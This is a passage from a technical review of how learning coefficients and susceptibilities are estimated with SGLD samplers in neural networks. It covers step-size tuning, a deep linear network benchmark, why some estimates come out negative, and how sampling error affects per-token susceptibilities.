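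To avoid stopping a chain too early, they inspect the recorded losses and wait until these level off, since even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate. They also say that extra steps never reduce accuracy. That is true for a stable chain near a quadratic minimum, but the divergence results and Larsson's analysis suggest that it can fail on degenerate losses.

### How preconditioned SGLD sets its step sizes

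The wide range of curvatures in a network is the main reason to give each weight its own step size. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* introduced a widely used way to do so, based on the RMSProp rule from neural network training. Hitchcock and Hoogland's version gives every weight i a running average v_i of its squared gradients, starting at 1, and repeats four operations:

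1. Draw a batch and compute its gradient g_i for every weight.
2. Replace v_i by b·v_i + (1 − b)·g_i², where b is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes.
3. Set the weight's own step size to ε_i = ε/(√v_i + δ), where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Apply the SGLD update with ε_i in place of ε, both in front of the gradient and the pull and as the variance of the noise.

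A weight with typical gradients of 10 takes steps about 100 times smaller than a weight with typical gradients of 0.1. If ε_i were constant, these different step sizes would not change the target distribution, because the movement towards low loss and the noise variance both scale with ε_i. In the quadratic example, ε_i would replace ε in the formula for v.

In that example, the weight has a spread of about 1/√(nβh), so its typical gradient is proportional to √h. Dividing the base step size by this gradient makes ε_i·a grow as √h instead of h. A hundredfold difference in curvature then produces only a tenfold difference in ε_i·a, so a single base step size suits more of the weights.

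In practice ε_i depends on the gradients and hence on the weights, which slightly changes the distribution that the chain samples. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) includes a correction term for this. Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode omits this term, which should matter little if the running averages change slowly.

A step size chosen for plain SGLD does not carry over to the preconditioned sampler. If a weight's gradients are typically 0.01 and δ is much smaller, a base step size of 0.001 becomes an actual step size of 0.1. With γ = 300, the pull alone gives ε_i·γ = 30, above the stability limit of 4.

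### The benchmark and its known values

Hitchcock and Hoogland's 2025 benchmark improves on the earlier tests mainly in how it obtains the true coefficient. Solutions of the same deep linear network can have different coefficients even when they compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two 2 × 2 matrices and the target for their product is zero. If the second matrix is invertible, all four entries of the first must be zero, so the loss rises in four directions and the coefficient is 2. If both matrices are zero, there are more ways to change them while keeping the product at zero, and the coefficient is 3/2. Both values are below half the parameter count, which is 4.

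In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest learning coefficient among all the optimal settings of a deep linear network. Hitchcock and Hoogland construct settings that attain this minimum and call them special parameters. They then apply random invertible changes of basis between the layers, which change the weights but not the coefficient.

They also generate less degenerate solutions, called generic parameters. They calculate the coefficient for these from the ranks of products of consecutive matrices, using a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. This requires solving a series of integer optimization problems and becomes infeasible for large networks, so these tests only cover networks with up to roughly 10,000 parameters.

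| Approximate size | Layers | Width | Solutions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 parameters | 2–5 | 5–50 | Generic and special |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | Special |
| 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | Special |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | Special |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | Special |

The experiments use 100 random learning problems, with one chain of 50,000 steps for each estimate. The first 90% of each chain is burn-in. The dataset has a million examples, and each batch has 500. The settings are γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000.

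The five samplers are plain SGLD, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD both adapt the step sizes, and AdamSGLD also replaces the current gradient with a running average. SGHMC gives the parameters momentum and friction, and SGNHT also adjusts the friction during the run.

### What the benchmark found

Hitchcock and Hoogland measure accuracy by the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive for an underestimate. All five samplers reached an average error near zero at some step size on the special parameters. This alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because an estimate that rises from too low to too high must pass through the true value, as the quadratic example shows. The range of step sizes that gave accurate estimates is more informative, and it was wider for the two adaptive samplers, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD.

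The samplers also differ in how often they fail. At step sizes where plain SGLD had an average error near zero, a significant fraction of its chains diverged and returned no estimate. The average leaves those chains out, so it makes SGLD look better than it is. When Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the samplers on both average error and variance, they kept only step sizes at which fewer than 10% of the estimates had failed. The adaptive samplers again had the best combination of the two. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, less clear at 100,000 and smaller at 100 million.

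They also ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, at least in the larger models. Their rankings became reliable at smaller step sizes than their estimated values did. This is consistent with chains that stop early underestimating every coefficient but preserving the order, and it gives the comparison view some support. But the pairs may be easy to rank, because the networks within a size class differ greatly in width and depth. Wang and colleagues found that two attention heads in one transformer can have nearly equal coefficients, and the benchmark does not measure how often a sampler would rank such a pair correctly.

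Above a certain step size, the RMSProp version of the sampler produces large spikes in the loss and estimates that are orders of magnitude above half the parameter count. AdamSGLD, the other adaptive sampler, deteriorates gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss that the steps are too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore consider RMSProp easier to tune when the true value is unknown.

The sampler's estimates still have a bias that depends on the kind of solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic parameters in the smallest networks, using the most accurate step size for each sampler.

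| Sampler | More degenerate (special) | Less degenerate (generic) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | Underestimates | Accurate |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD | Little or mild overestimation | Overestimate systematically |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Similar accuracy, more spread | Similar accuracy, less spread |

All five samplers had higher variance at the special parameters. Raising the step size did not correct plain SGLD's underestimates there and mostly produced more failed runs. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the adaptive samplers overestimate at generic parameters.

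Part of the underestimate could come from the estimator itself. The special parameters have a multiplicity m greater than 1, which adds a factor to the volume law and makes even a perfect sampler's estimate too low by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). At the benchmark's temperature, this is 0.09 per unit of m − 1. This shortfall cannot be the main cause, because it also applies to the other samplers, which do not show plain SGLD's bias.

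These biases exaggerate the gap between special and generic solutions. For a given network and target function, the special solution has the lowest coefficient. Plain SGLD underestimates this low value, while the adaptive samplers overestimate the higher values of generic solutions. A ranking may still be correct, but a claim that one solution is twice as complex as another may not be.

### The attention-head test

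Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared plain and RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD on a language model with four attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. They estimated the weight-refined coefficients of individual heads at checkpoints throughout training, with step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. They present detailed results for only one head, in the third layer.

The preconditioned sampler produced similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, with fewer spikes in the loss. When the steps were too large, it returned invalid numbers. Plain SGLD's curves were inconsistent, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that it can return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of a problem. In the quadratic example, step sizes between those that are accurate and those that diverge carry the same risk.

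"Inaccurate" is an inference, because nobody knows the head's true coefficient. If two step sizes give different curves, at least one is wrong, but matching curves could both be wrong in the same way. The preconditioned sampler systematically overestimates coefficients at generic parameters, which shows that a low-variance estimate can still be biased. The test is therefore stronger evidence against untuned plain SGLD than for the accuracy of the preconditioned version. It is relevant to Baker and colleagues' results, which came from plain SGLD at ε = 0.001, though on a different model and possibly with different settings otherwise.

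### From linear networks to transformers

Success on deep linear networks shows that a sampler can handle one family of degenerate minima. In that family, as Hitchcock and Hoogland note, the coefficient equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In other models, half that number is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction but a coefficient of 1/4 rather than 1/2, because it rises more slowly than a quadratic near its minimum. Nonlinear networks may have minima like this, which the deep linear benchmark does not test.

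The benchmark's settings also differ from those of Baker and colleagues. The benchmark discards 45,000 steps before recording and uses γ = 1 with nβ near 72,000, while Baker and colleagues used γ = 300, nβ = 30 and chains of a few hundred steps. By Ji and colleagues' formula, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds almost 0.5 to the estimate at the benchmark's settings, but only about 0.045 at those of Baker and colleagues. Accurate estimates at the benchmark's settings therefore do not imply accurate estimates at the other settings. Language model training also stops before reaching a minimum, so chains can reach a lower loss than at w*. At the benchmark's exact optima, this can happen only through noise in the data.

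The true learning coefficient is known for few nonlinear networks. Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate their estimates for an image classifier because they do not know its coefficient, and Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that checking nonlinear networks would require new mathematics. Cullen and colleagues did derive a coefficient for modular addition, but they tested only whether their estimates grew in proportion to it.

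Deep linear networks cannot provide the missing benchmark for single components. If only one matrix varies, the network's output is linear in that matrix and the loss is exactly quadratic. The refined coefficient is then half the number of directions in which the loss curves, and the test reduces to the solvable case above. An attention head multiplies several of its own matrices together and passes some of the products through a nonlinear function, so its loss can be degenerate even when the rest of the network stays fixed. A benchmark for single heads would need components with that structure and a known coefficient.

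## Why some estimates are negative

A network's true learning coefficient λ is never negative, because the volume of low-loss parameter settings cannot grow as the allowed excess loss shrinks. A negative estimate of it must therefore be wrong, even when the true value is unknown. The estimator nβ·(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)) is negative whenever the draws have a lower average loss than the baseline L(w*). This can happen because w* is not a minimum, the chain has moved to a region of lower loss, or the baseline comes from a noisy batch. A single token's share can also be negative when the sampler and the baseline are both sound.

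### Checkpoints that are not minima

Suppose the loss near w* is a pure slope, L(w) = L(w*) + g·x, where x = w − w* and g is the gradient. The localized posterior is then proportional to

exp( −nβ·g·x − (γ/2)·‖x‖² )

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with variance 1/γ per parameter and its center at x = −(nβ/γ)·g. The draws therefore gather downhill from w*, where the pull balances the slope. Their average excess loss is −nβ·‖g‖²/γ, and multiplying by nβ gives

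λ̂ = −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives this result and extends it to losses with curvature. For one weight with curvature h, again writing a = nβh + γ, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβh/(2a) − (nβ)²·g²·(a + γ)/(2a²)

The first term is the estimate a perfect sampler would give at the minimum, and the second is the effect of the slope g. With nβ = 30, h = 1 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.48 at g = 0, 0.33 at g = 0.1 and −0.12 at g = 0.2. It changes sign at about g = 0.18.

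Without the pull, the formula reduces to ½ − nβ·g²/(2h), where g²/(2h) is exactly the height of the loss at w* above the bottom of the valley. The estimate is negative once this height exceeds λ/(nβ). For a component with a coefficient of 3 and nβ = 30, that threshold is 0.1 nats.

A stronger pull brings a negative estimate closer to zero but does not make it positive, and it can turn a positive estimate negative. At g = 0.15, raising γ from 1 to 300 changes the estimate from 0.15 to −0.01, because the stronger pull reduces the curvature's contribution more than the slope's.

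The size of the effect also depends on whether the chain has time to move to lower loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500. Ji and colleagues ran 160 steps for single heads and averaged over all of them, including the nominal burn-in. The table shows the results of applying the pure-slope formula to these settings and to those of Baker and colleagues.

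| Settings | nβ | γ | ε | Slope effect after settling | Slope effect over the averaged steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 30 | 300 | 0.001 | −3·‖g‖² | −3·‖g‖² |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | −90,000·‖g‖² | −73·‖g‖² |
| Ji and colleagues, single heads | 1.77 | 0.012 | 0.000025 | −261·‖g‖² | −0.003·‖g‖² |

A short chain with a weak pull can therefore give a positive estimate at a checkpoint where a longer chain would give a strongly negative one, so a positive estimate is not evidence that the checkpoint is a minimum.

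Cai's experiments are consistent with the slope explanation. Cai trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits and ran five chains at every checkpoint, with nβ = 10,000. The average estimate was −15,513 before training and −3,161 after one epoch (one pass through the training data). It turned positive between epochs 8 and 9 and reached 373 at epoch 100. An estimate of −3,161 means that the draws had an average loss about 0.32 below the checkpoint's 0.79, so the chain was in effect continuing to train the network.

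Fully trained networks can have the same problem when the sampler uses a loss other than the training loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the estimator approximates a true coefficient near a local minimum of the loss it is given. The loss used for a data-refined coefficient may not have a minimum at w*, so a head's coefficient on computer code could be negative even if its ordinary coefficient is sound.

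A simple test is to run gradient descent from w* without noise, on the same loss and with the same weights free to move. If the loss falls to or below the average loss over the draws, the slope alone can explain the negative estimate.

### Chains that reach a lower-loss region

An estimate can also be negative at a true local minimum. Lau and colleagues warn that a chain may move into a region with lower loss than its starting point. If it stays there, the estimate is roughly the new region's coefficient minus nβ times the drop in loss.

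Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in an early application of the estimator, described in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. At many of its critical points, where the gradient is zero, the weight vectors form a regular polygon. The most degenerate of these polygons have four corners and a high loss.

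Chen and colleagues first used the same settings at every critical point, because they could not predict which ones a training run would visit. Some estimates at highly degenerate points were negative, and the recorded losses showed chains dropping to a lower level. The order of the estimates still matched the theory, which gives some support to the view that they are useful for comparison.

For a second set of estimates, they adjusted the sampler to each group of three critical points with similar losses. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. They chose the step sizes by hand so that most chains passed. The remaining chains gave average estimates of 7.7 for the pentagon (theoretical value 7), 9.9 for a pentagon with one extra positive bias (theoretical value 8.5), and 9.0 for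 the hexagon (theoretical value 8.5).

This procedure removes chains with low estimates and keeps those with high ones, which raises the average. The standard deviation of the remaining chains also leaves out the variation that the filter removed. All three averages are above their theoretical values, although other errors could also explain this.

The hand-tuned step sizes rise a hundredfold from the most degenerate polygons to the least, while the estimates rise from 0 to more than 9. Small steps lower an estimate if the chain stops before it has spread out, so the step sizes could explain part of this increase. They cannot explain all of it, because the estimates also differ within groups that share a step size, mostly in the expected order.

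The filter can also miss an escape that makes the estimate much too low but not negative. Suppose a chain starts at the pentagon and moves to the pentagon with the extra bias, which lowers the loss by about 0.007. With 5,000 examples and the recommended temperature, nβ is about 587, so the estimate would be 8.5 − 4.1 = 4.4 instead of 7. By the gamma distribution, only about 4% of the draws in the new region would have a lower loss than the starting point, so this chain could pass the 5% rule.

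*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) selects settings instead of chains. It describes a search that continued until a single setting gave "healthy" sampling at every selected checkpoint. Using one setting avoids mixing step sizes in a comparison, but the search still favors settings at which the chains behave well, whether or not those settings give accurate values.

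Plots of the individual chains can reveal an escape. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends plotting the running estimate against the number of steps, alongside each chain's curve. A slope at w* pulls every chain down from the beginning, whereas an escape typically appears as a later drop in some chains. As a further check, if gradient descent stays at w* when started there but reaches a lower loss when started from a late draw, the chain has left the original valley.

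Lau and colleagues list smaller steps, shorter chains and a stronger pull as possible remedies, but each has a drawback. Smaller steps and shorter chains may explore too little, and Cullen and colleagues warn that very small steps may "freeze" a chain, giving an estimate close to zero. Too strong a pull outweighs the gradient. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the pull strength γ between 1 and 10 and lowering the step size gradually, while lengthening the chain enough that the loss still levels off. Changing γ for only the troublesome checkpoints would also make estimates hard to compare across checkpoints, since Cullen and colleagues found that the estimate for one trained model varied by orders of magnitude with γ and the step size.

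### Baselines from noisy batches

The estimator multiplies any error in the baseline, L(w*), by nβ. If the program computes L(w*) on one batch and the batch loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the estimate has an error of about 3 at nβ = 30. This is enough to make a small component's estimated coefficient negative. If all the chains use the same baseline, they all have the same error, so comparing them does not reveal it.

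Recomputing L(w*) on new data, or on the full dataset as in Lau and colleagues' procedure, tests whether the baseline is the only source of error. If it is, the estimate will shift by nβ times the change in L(w*). If the full dataset is too large, the program can evaluate w* on the same batches as the sampled weights and average the differences in loss, which cancels much of the noise.

This problem can affect a susceptibility but not a token's share, because a program can compute the loss of one token in one context exactly. If the baseline in the component observable φ_C is too high by b, a covariance taken within the component chain stays the same, since subtracting a constant does not affect it. But the estimator of Baker and colleagues combines averages from two chains, so it changes by b·( ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩ ), which could reverse the sign of a small susceptibility.

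### Tokens whose shares are negative without an error

Training lowers the average loss and may leave individual tokens far from their own minima. At an exact minimum of L, the gradients of the tokens' losses average to zero, but one token's gradient g_xy is usually not zero. To second order in the displacement x, the token's share is

λ̂_xy ≈ nβ·( g_xy·⟨x⟩ + ½·tr(H_xy·⟨xxᵀ⟩) )

H_xy is the matrix of second derivatives of the token's loss, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term averages the curvature of the token's loss over all directions, with more weight on directions where the draws spread farther.

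If the draws are centered on w*, the first term vanishes. The share is then negative when the token's loss curves downwards, on balance, along the directions the chain moves in. For example, if a model has one weight and two equally common tokens whose losses have curvatures of 3 and −1, the average loss has curvature 1. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the tokens' shares are 1.45 and −0.48. Their mean is 0.48, which is the correct estimate for the model at these settings. Setting the negative share to zero would raise the mean to 0.73.

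The first term matters when the valley is asymmetric, because the draws then lie on average towards its gentler side. For example, if L = w²/2 + w³/6 near w* = 0, the average displacement is about −1/(2nβ) when the pull is negligible. This displacement contributes −0.5 to the estimate for a token with a slope of 1, and raising nβ does not remove that contribution.

Reflecting each draw through w* separates the effect of the slope from that of the curvature. For a draw at w* + x, the program also computes the token's loss at w* − x. Half the sum of the two loss changes contains the effect of the curvature, and half their difference contains the effect of the slope. Random error or a faulty baseline is unlikely to explain a share that stays negative in longer chains and across chain seeds while the model's estimate is positive and stable.

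A negative share means that the token's loss falls on average when the weights move in ways that barely raise the model's overall loss. *Interpreting Complexity* treats the share as a measure of complexity, but a computation's complexity cannot be below zero. In that essay's digit experiment, the loss changes for correctly labeled images were near zero, where a small shift can change the sign. The mislabeled images, which the model had memorized, had clearly higher shares, so the main comparison does not depend on the sign.

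A coefficient sampled on one token's own loss would be negative more often, because w* is rarely a minimum of that loss. The pure-slope formula gives a coefficient of −3 for a token gradient of norm 1 with the settings of Baker and colleagues.

Susceptibilities can take either sign, so a negative value is not evidence about the quality of the sampling. A faulty w* can still distort the estimates, however. If a component's chain moves to lower loss than at w*, ⟨φ_C⟩_C becomes negative, and the second term in Baker and colleagues' estimator changes sign for every token.

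### Changing the baseline, the directions or the sign

One remedy for a negative estimate is to lower the baseline. Cai compared three baselines on the same draws: the loss at the checkpoint, the lowest loss recorded along the chain, and the lowest loss recorded along a chain from the final checkpoint. The table shows the averages over the five networks, and includes two estimates that need no baseline.

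| Epoch | Checkpoint baseline | Chain minimum | Final-checkpoint minimum | Raw variance | Noise-corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

Both alternative baselines give positive estimates, but these fall through training, whereas the estimate with the checkpoint baseline rises. A researcher could therefore report either growing or shrinking complexity from the same chains, depending on the baseline.

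The chain minimum is also biased when the recorded losses are noisy, because it tends to come from a batch where noise lowered the loss. Cai tested this on the loss u², which has a true coefficient of 0.5, with nβ = 10,000 and artificial noise in the recorded losses, and got an estimate of about 11. The lowest recorded loss was only about 0.001 below the true minimum, but multiplying by nβ made this an error of about 10.

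Another remedy is to keep the sampler from moving along the gradient. In an early experiment on networks that had learned modular addition, the researchers restricted each chain to directions perpendicular to the gradient at its starting point. For a quadratic loss, this removes the slope's effect because the linear term g·x is zero everywhere in the remaining space. The estimates at 25 checkpoints tracked the loss on held-out data and changed when the network moved from memorizing to generalizing. The researchers also adjusted the temperature, so their result does not show how much the restriction helped on its own.

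The restriction also changes the quantity being estimated, because the estimate now covers only a slice through the valley. In a quadratic valley, losing one direction lowers the coefficient by at most ½, which hardly matters for a large model. Any downward curvature in the slice can still make the estimate negative. The restriction also does not remove the slopes for individual tokens, because their gradients point in different directions from the average gradient. If the program estimates the gradient from a small batch, part of the true slope remains too.

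Clipping, which replaces negative estimates with zero, only hides the problem and biases the average upward, since it removes negative errors and keeps positive ones. If the true value is 0 and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, clipped estimates average 0.4. In one of Cai's toy tests, a clipped variance-based estimate averaged 1.83 with two noisy loss measurements per draw and 0.43 with 64.

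### Estimating from the variance of the loss

The baseline can be avoided altogether. The gamma distribution of the excess loss, whose mean gives the usual estimator, has a variance of λ/(nβ)². The coefficient therefore also equals

λ̂_V = (nβ)²·Var(L)

Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so the estimate can be computed without knowing L(w*). Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to the true coefficient under the usual assumptions of singular learning theory.

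An estimate based on a variance is never negative, but it can still be wrong. For a pure slope, it equals +(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, which is the same size as the ordinary estimator's error but has the opposite sign. Cai's formula for a slope with curvature shows when this matters. The table again uses one weight with h = 1 and nβ = 30, for which the true coefficient is 0.5.

| γ | Slope g | Ordinary estimate | Variance estimate |
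|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

With a weak pull, the draws move down to the real minimum, and the variance reflects the valley around it. With a strong pull, they stay on the slope, which accounts for about 96% of the variance estimate. A negative value from the ordinary estimator is at least a warning, whereas the variance estimator returns a plausible positive number.

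The recorded loss varies because the weights move and because each batch contains different examples, and the estimator multiplies both variances by (nβ)². Cai's correction evaluates the loss on N separate batches at each recorded setting of the weights. It estimates the batch noise from the spread of those N losses, then subtracts the contribution of that noise from the variance of their averages across settings. For a given chain, the corrected value is unbiased if the evaluation batches are independent of the batches used to run the chain and the result is not clipped. Random error can then make it slightly negative.

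On the loss u², the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected variance gave 0.58. The exact value for Cai's step size is 0.55, so most of the gap between 0.58 and 0.5 comes from the sampler's finite steps, which the correction does not address.

In the digit classifiers, batch noise made up 55.1% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while the corrected variance, which excludes batch noise, rose. Cai repeated the test at four localization strengths, and the corrected variance fell early in training and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and strength.

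The late rise is hard to interpret as a change in the learning coefficient. When Cai subtracted the part of each loss change that the checkpoint's gradient predicts, the rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai regards this subtraction as a diagnostic, not an exact correction for the slope. The corrected value at epoch 40 also ranged from 65 to 840, depending on the localization strength. At the main setting, the draws moved away from the checkpoint by about the full norm of the network's weights. That distance is at least twice the limit that Ji and colleagues set for a local draw, and about what would be expected if only the localization pull restrained the draws.

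Cai's paper is a single-author preprint, and the only neural networks it tests are small image classifiers of one design. Cai discloses that generative AI tools helped with the derivations, software and writing, but not with generating the data. The slope formulas are short enough to check by hand, but the neural network results still need independent replication. Those tests evaluated each recorded setting on 512 batches of 64 images, or 32,768 images. Using all 60,000 training images would have taken less than twice as much computation and left no batch noise to correct. The method is therefore more useful for datasets too large to evaluate in full.

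Single tokens can still have negative values under the variance estimate. A token's natural share of that estimate is (nβ)²·Cov(ℓ_xy, L), because these shares average to the whole model's value. The share is negative when the token's loss tends to fall as the average loss rises.

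## Sampling error, random seeds and compute cost

Even a well-tuned chain around a true minimum gives an inexact estimate, because it has a limited number of draws and each draw is close to the one before. The resulting error varies randomly from run to run. It is usually small relative to the learning coefficient of a whole attention head, but it can be much larger than the susceptibility of a single token.

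### How many independent draws a chain contains

The autocorrelation ρ_k of a quantity is the correlation between its value at one draw and its value k draws later. When autocorrelation is positive, an average over N draws is only as precise as an average over a smaller number of independent draws:

N_eff = N / ( 1 + 2·(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …) )

N_eff is the effective sample size. If neighboring draws have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically, 100 draws estimate the mean about as precisely as 5 independent ones.

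In a quadratic valley, each SGLD update multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − εa/2 and adds fresh noise, where a = nβh + γ as before. The correlation between the weight's current and earlier positions therefore falls to about 37% after 2/(εa) steps, which can serve as the chain's correlation time. This time is longest in a flat direction, at 2/(εγ) steps, because h = 0 there and only the pull brings the weight back.

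For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used ε = 0.00001 and γ = 300, which gives a memory of about 670 steps. They ran four chains, each with 100 draws taken 55 steps apart, so each chain covered 5,500 steps, only about eight times the memory. Near its minimum, a loss depends on the squared displacement. The autocorrelation of the squared displacement decays twice as fast as that of the displacement itself, but neighboring draws of the loss still have a correlation of 0.85. The 400 draws therefore estimate the mean loss about as precisely as 33 independent draws would.

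This arithmetic ignores preconditioning, which Gordon and colleagues used. A weight with typical gradients of 0.1 would take steps about ten times as large, so its memory would be about 67 steps and the 400 draws would count as about 270 independent draws. The true number depends on the gradients, and researchers can estimate it from the autocorrelation of the recorded losses.

Moving along a perfectly flat direction does not change the average loss, so slow mixing in that direction does not affect the estimated learning coefficient. It can still affect the estimates for single tokens, because one token's loss may rise along that direction while another's falls.

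Memory also determines whether extra draws help. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to decide how to reweight training data so that a model would develop a chosen internal structure. For a 3-million-parameter language model, they took steps about a third as large as those of Baker and colleagues and recorded three times as many draws, which they describe as sampling the same process at a finer time resolution. If every step gives one draw, the effective sample size for a squared displacement in a flat direction barely changes, from 64 to 55. The extra computation mainly reduces the step-size error in that direction, from 8% to 2%.

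The table compares the memory with the length of each chain. The comparison does not account for preconditioning and assumes one step per draw where a paper gives only the number of draws.

| Chains | ε | γ | Memory in a flat direction | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 0.001 | 300 | 7 steps | 100 |
| Wang and Murfet, language model | 0.0003 | 300 | 22 steps | 300 |
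| Wang and Murfet, bracket classifiers | 0.000003 | 500 | 1,300 steps | 5,000 |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-14M | 0.00001 | 300 | 670 steps | 5,500 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 4 million steps | 4,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, single heads | 0.000025 | 0.012 | 6.7 million steps | 160 |

A large number of draws can contain little independent information. The four chains for each bracket classifier contain 20,000 draws, but in a flat direction these are equivalent to only about 15 independent samples of the squared displacement, because each step is small. Larger steps made the sampler unstable, so Wang and Murfet chose a small one.

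The formula for N_eff does not apply to the last two rows, because those chains end long before they settle in the flat directions. In those directions, each weight follows a random walk away from w*. Two independent random walks often appear strongly related, because the correlation between their recorded positions has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however many steps they contain. If the losses of two tokens slope along different flat directions, they can therefore look closely related in one chain and unrelated in the next.

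### Why coefficients settle sooner than susceptibilities

Under the gamma distribution, the excess loss of a draw has a standard deviation of √λ/(nβ), so the random error of λ̂ is √(λ/N_eff), where N_eff is the number of effective draws. For a head with λ = 25 and 40 effective draws, this error is 0.8, or about 3% of the estimate. The relative error shrinks as λ grows because errors in many directions partly cancel in the total loss.

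Batch noise adds to this error. If the recorded losses have a batch error of 0.1 nats and nβ = 30, averaging 400 draws leaves an error of 0.15 in λ̂. All 400 draws count because each uses a new batch. Batch noise does not average out this way in the variance-based estimate, so Cai subtracts it.

A susceptibility is a covariance, and its error behaves differently. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two quantities turns it into a correlation. When the true correlation is near zero, the estimate has a random error of about 1/√N_eff:

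- 0.05 with 400 independent draws
- 0.16 if only 40 draws are effectively independent

This error does not shrink as the component's learning coefficient grows, so a head can have nearly identical learning coefficients in every chain while its token susceptibilities differ widely between chains. The same applies to Bayesian influence functions, a method from Kreer and others. Gordon and colleagues describe this method as using SGLD covariances to trace a model's behavior to its data.

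The effective sample size (N_eff) for the correlation between two autocorrelated quantities is calculated from the products of their autocorrelations. These products decay faster than the autocorrelations themselves, so N_eff is somewhat larger than for an average. The table applies this calculation to squared displacements in flat directions at Gordon and colleagues' settings, again without preconditioning.

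| Model | Steps between draws | Effective draws for an average | Error of a near-zero correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 55 | 33 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-31M | 120 | 71 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-70M | 200 | 116 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-160M | 140 | 83 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 94 | 0.07 |

By this measure, Pythia-14M, the model whose tokens Gordon and colleagues studied in most detail, had the noisiest estimates.

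The estimator of Baker and colleagues has another source of random error. As noted earlier, it differs from an ordinary covariance by ⟨φ_C⟩_C·( ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩ − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C ). The two averages in the brackets come from separate chains, so their random errors do not cancel, and the estimator multiplies both by the mean of φ_C. That mean is √λ times the standard deviation of φ_C, where λ is the component's coefficient. If λ = 25, each kind of chain gives 400 independent draws, and the token's loss varies equally in both, the extra error is about 0.35 on the correlation scale, compared with an error of 0.05 for the ordinary covariance.

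Part of this extra error is common to all heads, since they share the same full-model average. Gordon and colleagues subtract each token's mean over heads before clustering, which removes much of the common part. The subtraction cannot remove the error in ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C, because each head's average comes from a different chain.

The slope of a token's loss at w* also adds noise. If the component's loss is quadratic and the draws are symmetric around w*, this slope makes the token's loss vary but contributes nothing to the true covariance. Tokens with steep slopes therefore have especially noisy susceptibility estimates. Also evaluating each token at the reflected draw, as described for negative shares, would cancel the slope's contribution but double the forward passes needed to score the tokens.

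### Many tokens, one set of draws

An error that seems modest for one token matters more when researchers search through hundreds of thousands. If none of Gordon and colleagues' 780,000 tokens had any true relation to a given head, about 35,000 would still have estimated correlations more than two standard errors from zero. With 40 effective draws, two standard errors is a correlation of 0.32. If the errors were independent between tokens, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.66, compared with 0.24 for 400 independent draws. A list of a head's most extreme tokens could therefore be largely noise.

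The errors are correlated across tokens because Baker and colleagues' estimator scores every token at the same sampled weights, so an unusual draw affects all of them. The expected number of false positives is still 35,000, but the number in a single run may be far higher or lower. The false positives also tend to be tokens whose losses rise and fall together along the chain. Because similar tokens often have similar loss traces, these false positives can look like a meaningful group.

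Shared draws make comparisons between tokens more precise. Within a component's chain, the difference between the covariances for tokens A and B equals the covariance of φ_C with ℓ_A − ℓ_B. If the two loss traces have a correlation of 0.9 and the same standard deviation, 400 independent draws give an error of 0.022 for the difference between the two correlations, compared with 0.071 if each token had separate draws. This supports the comparison view, at least for tokens in the same run.

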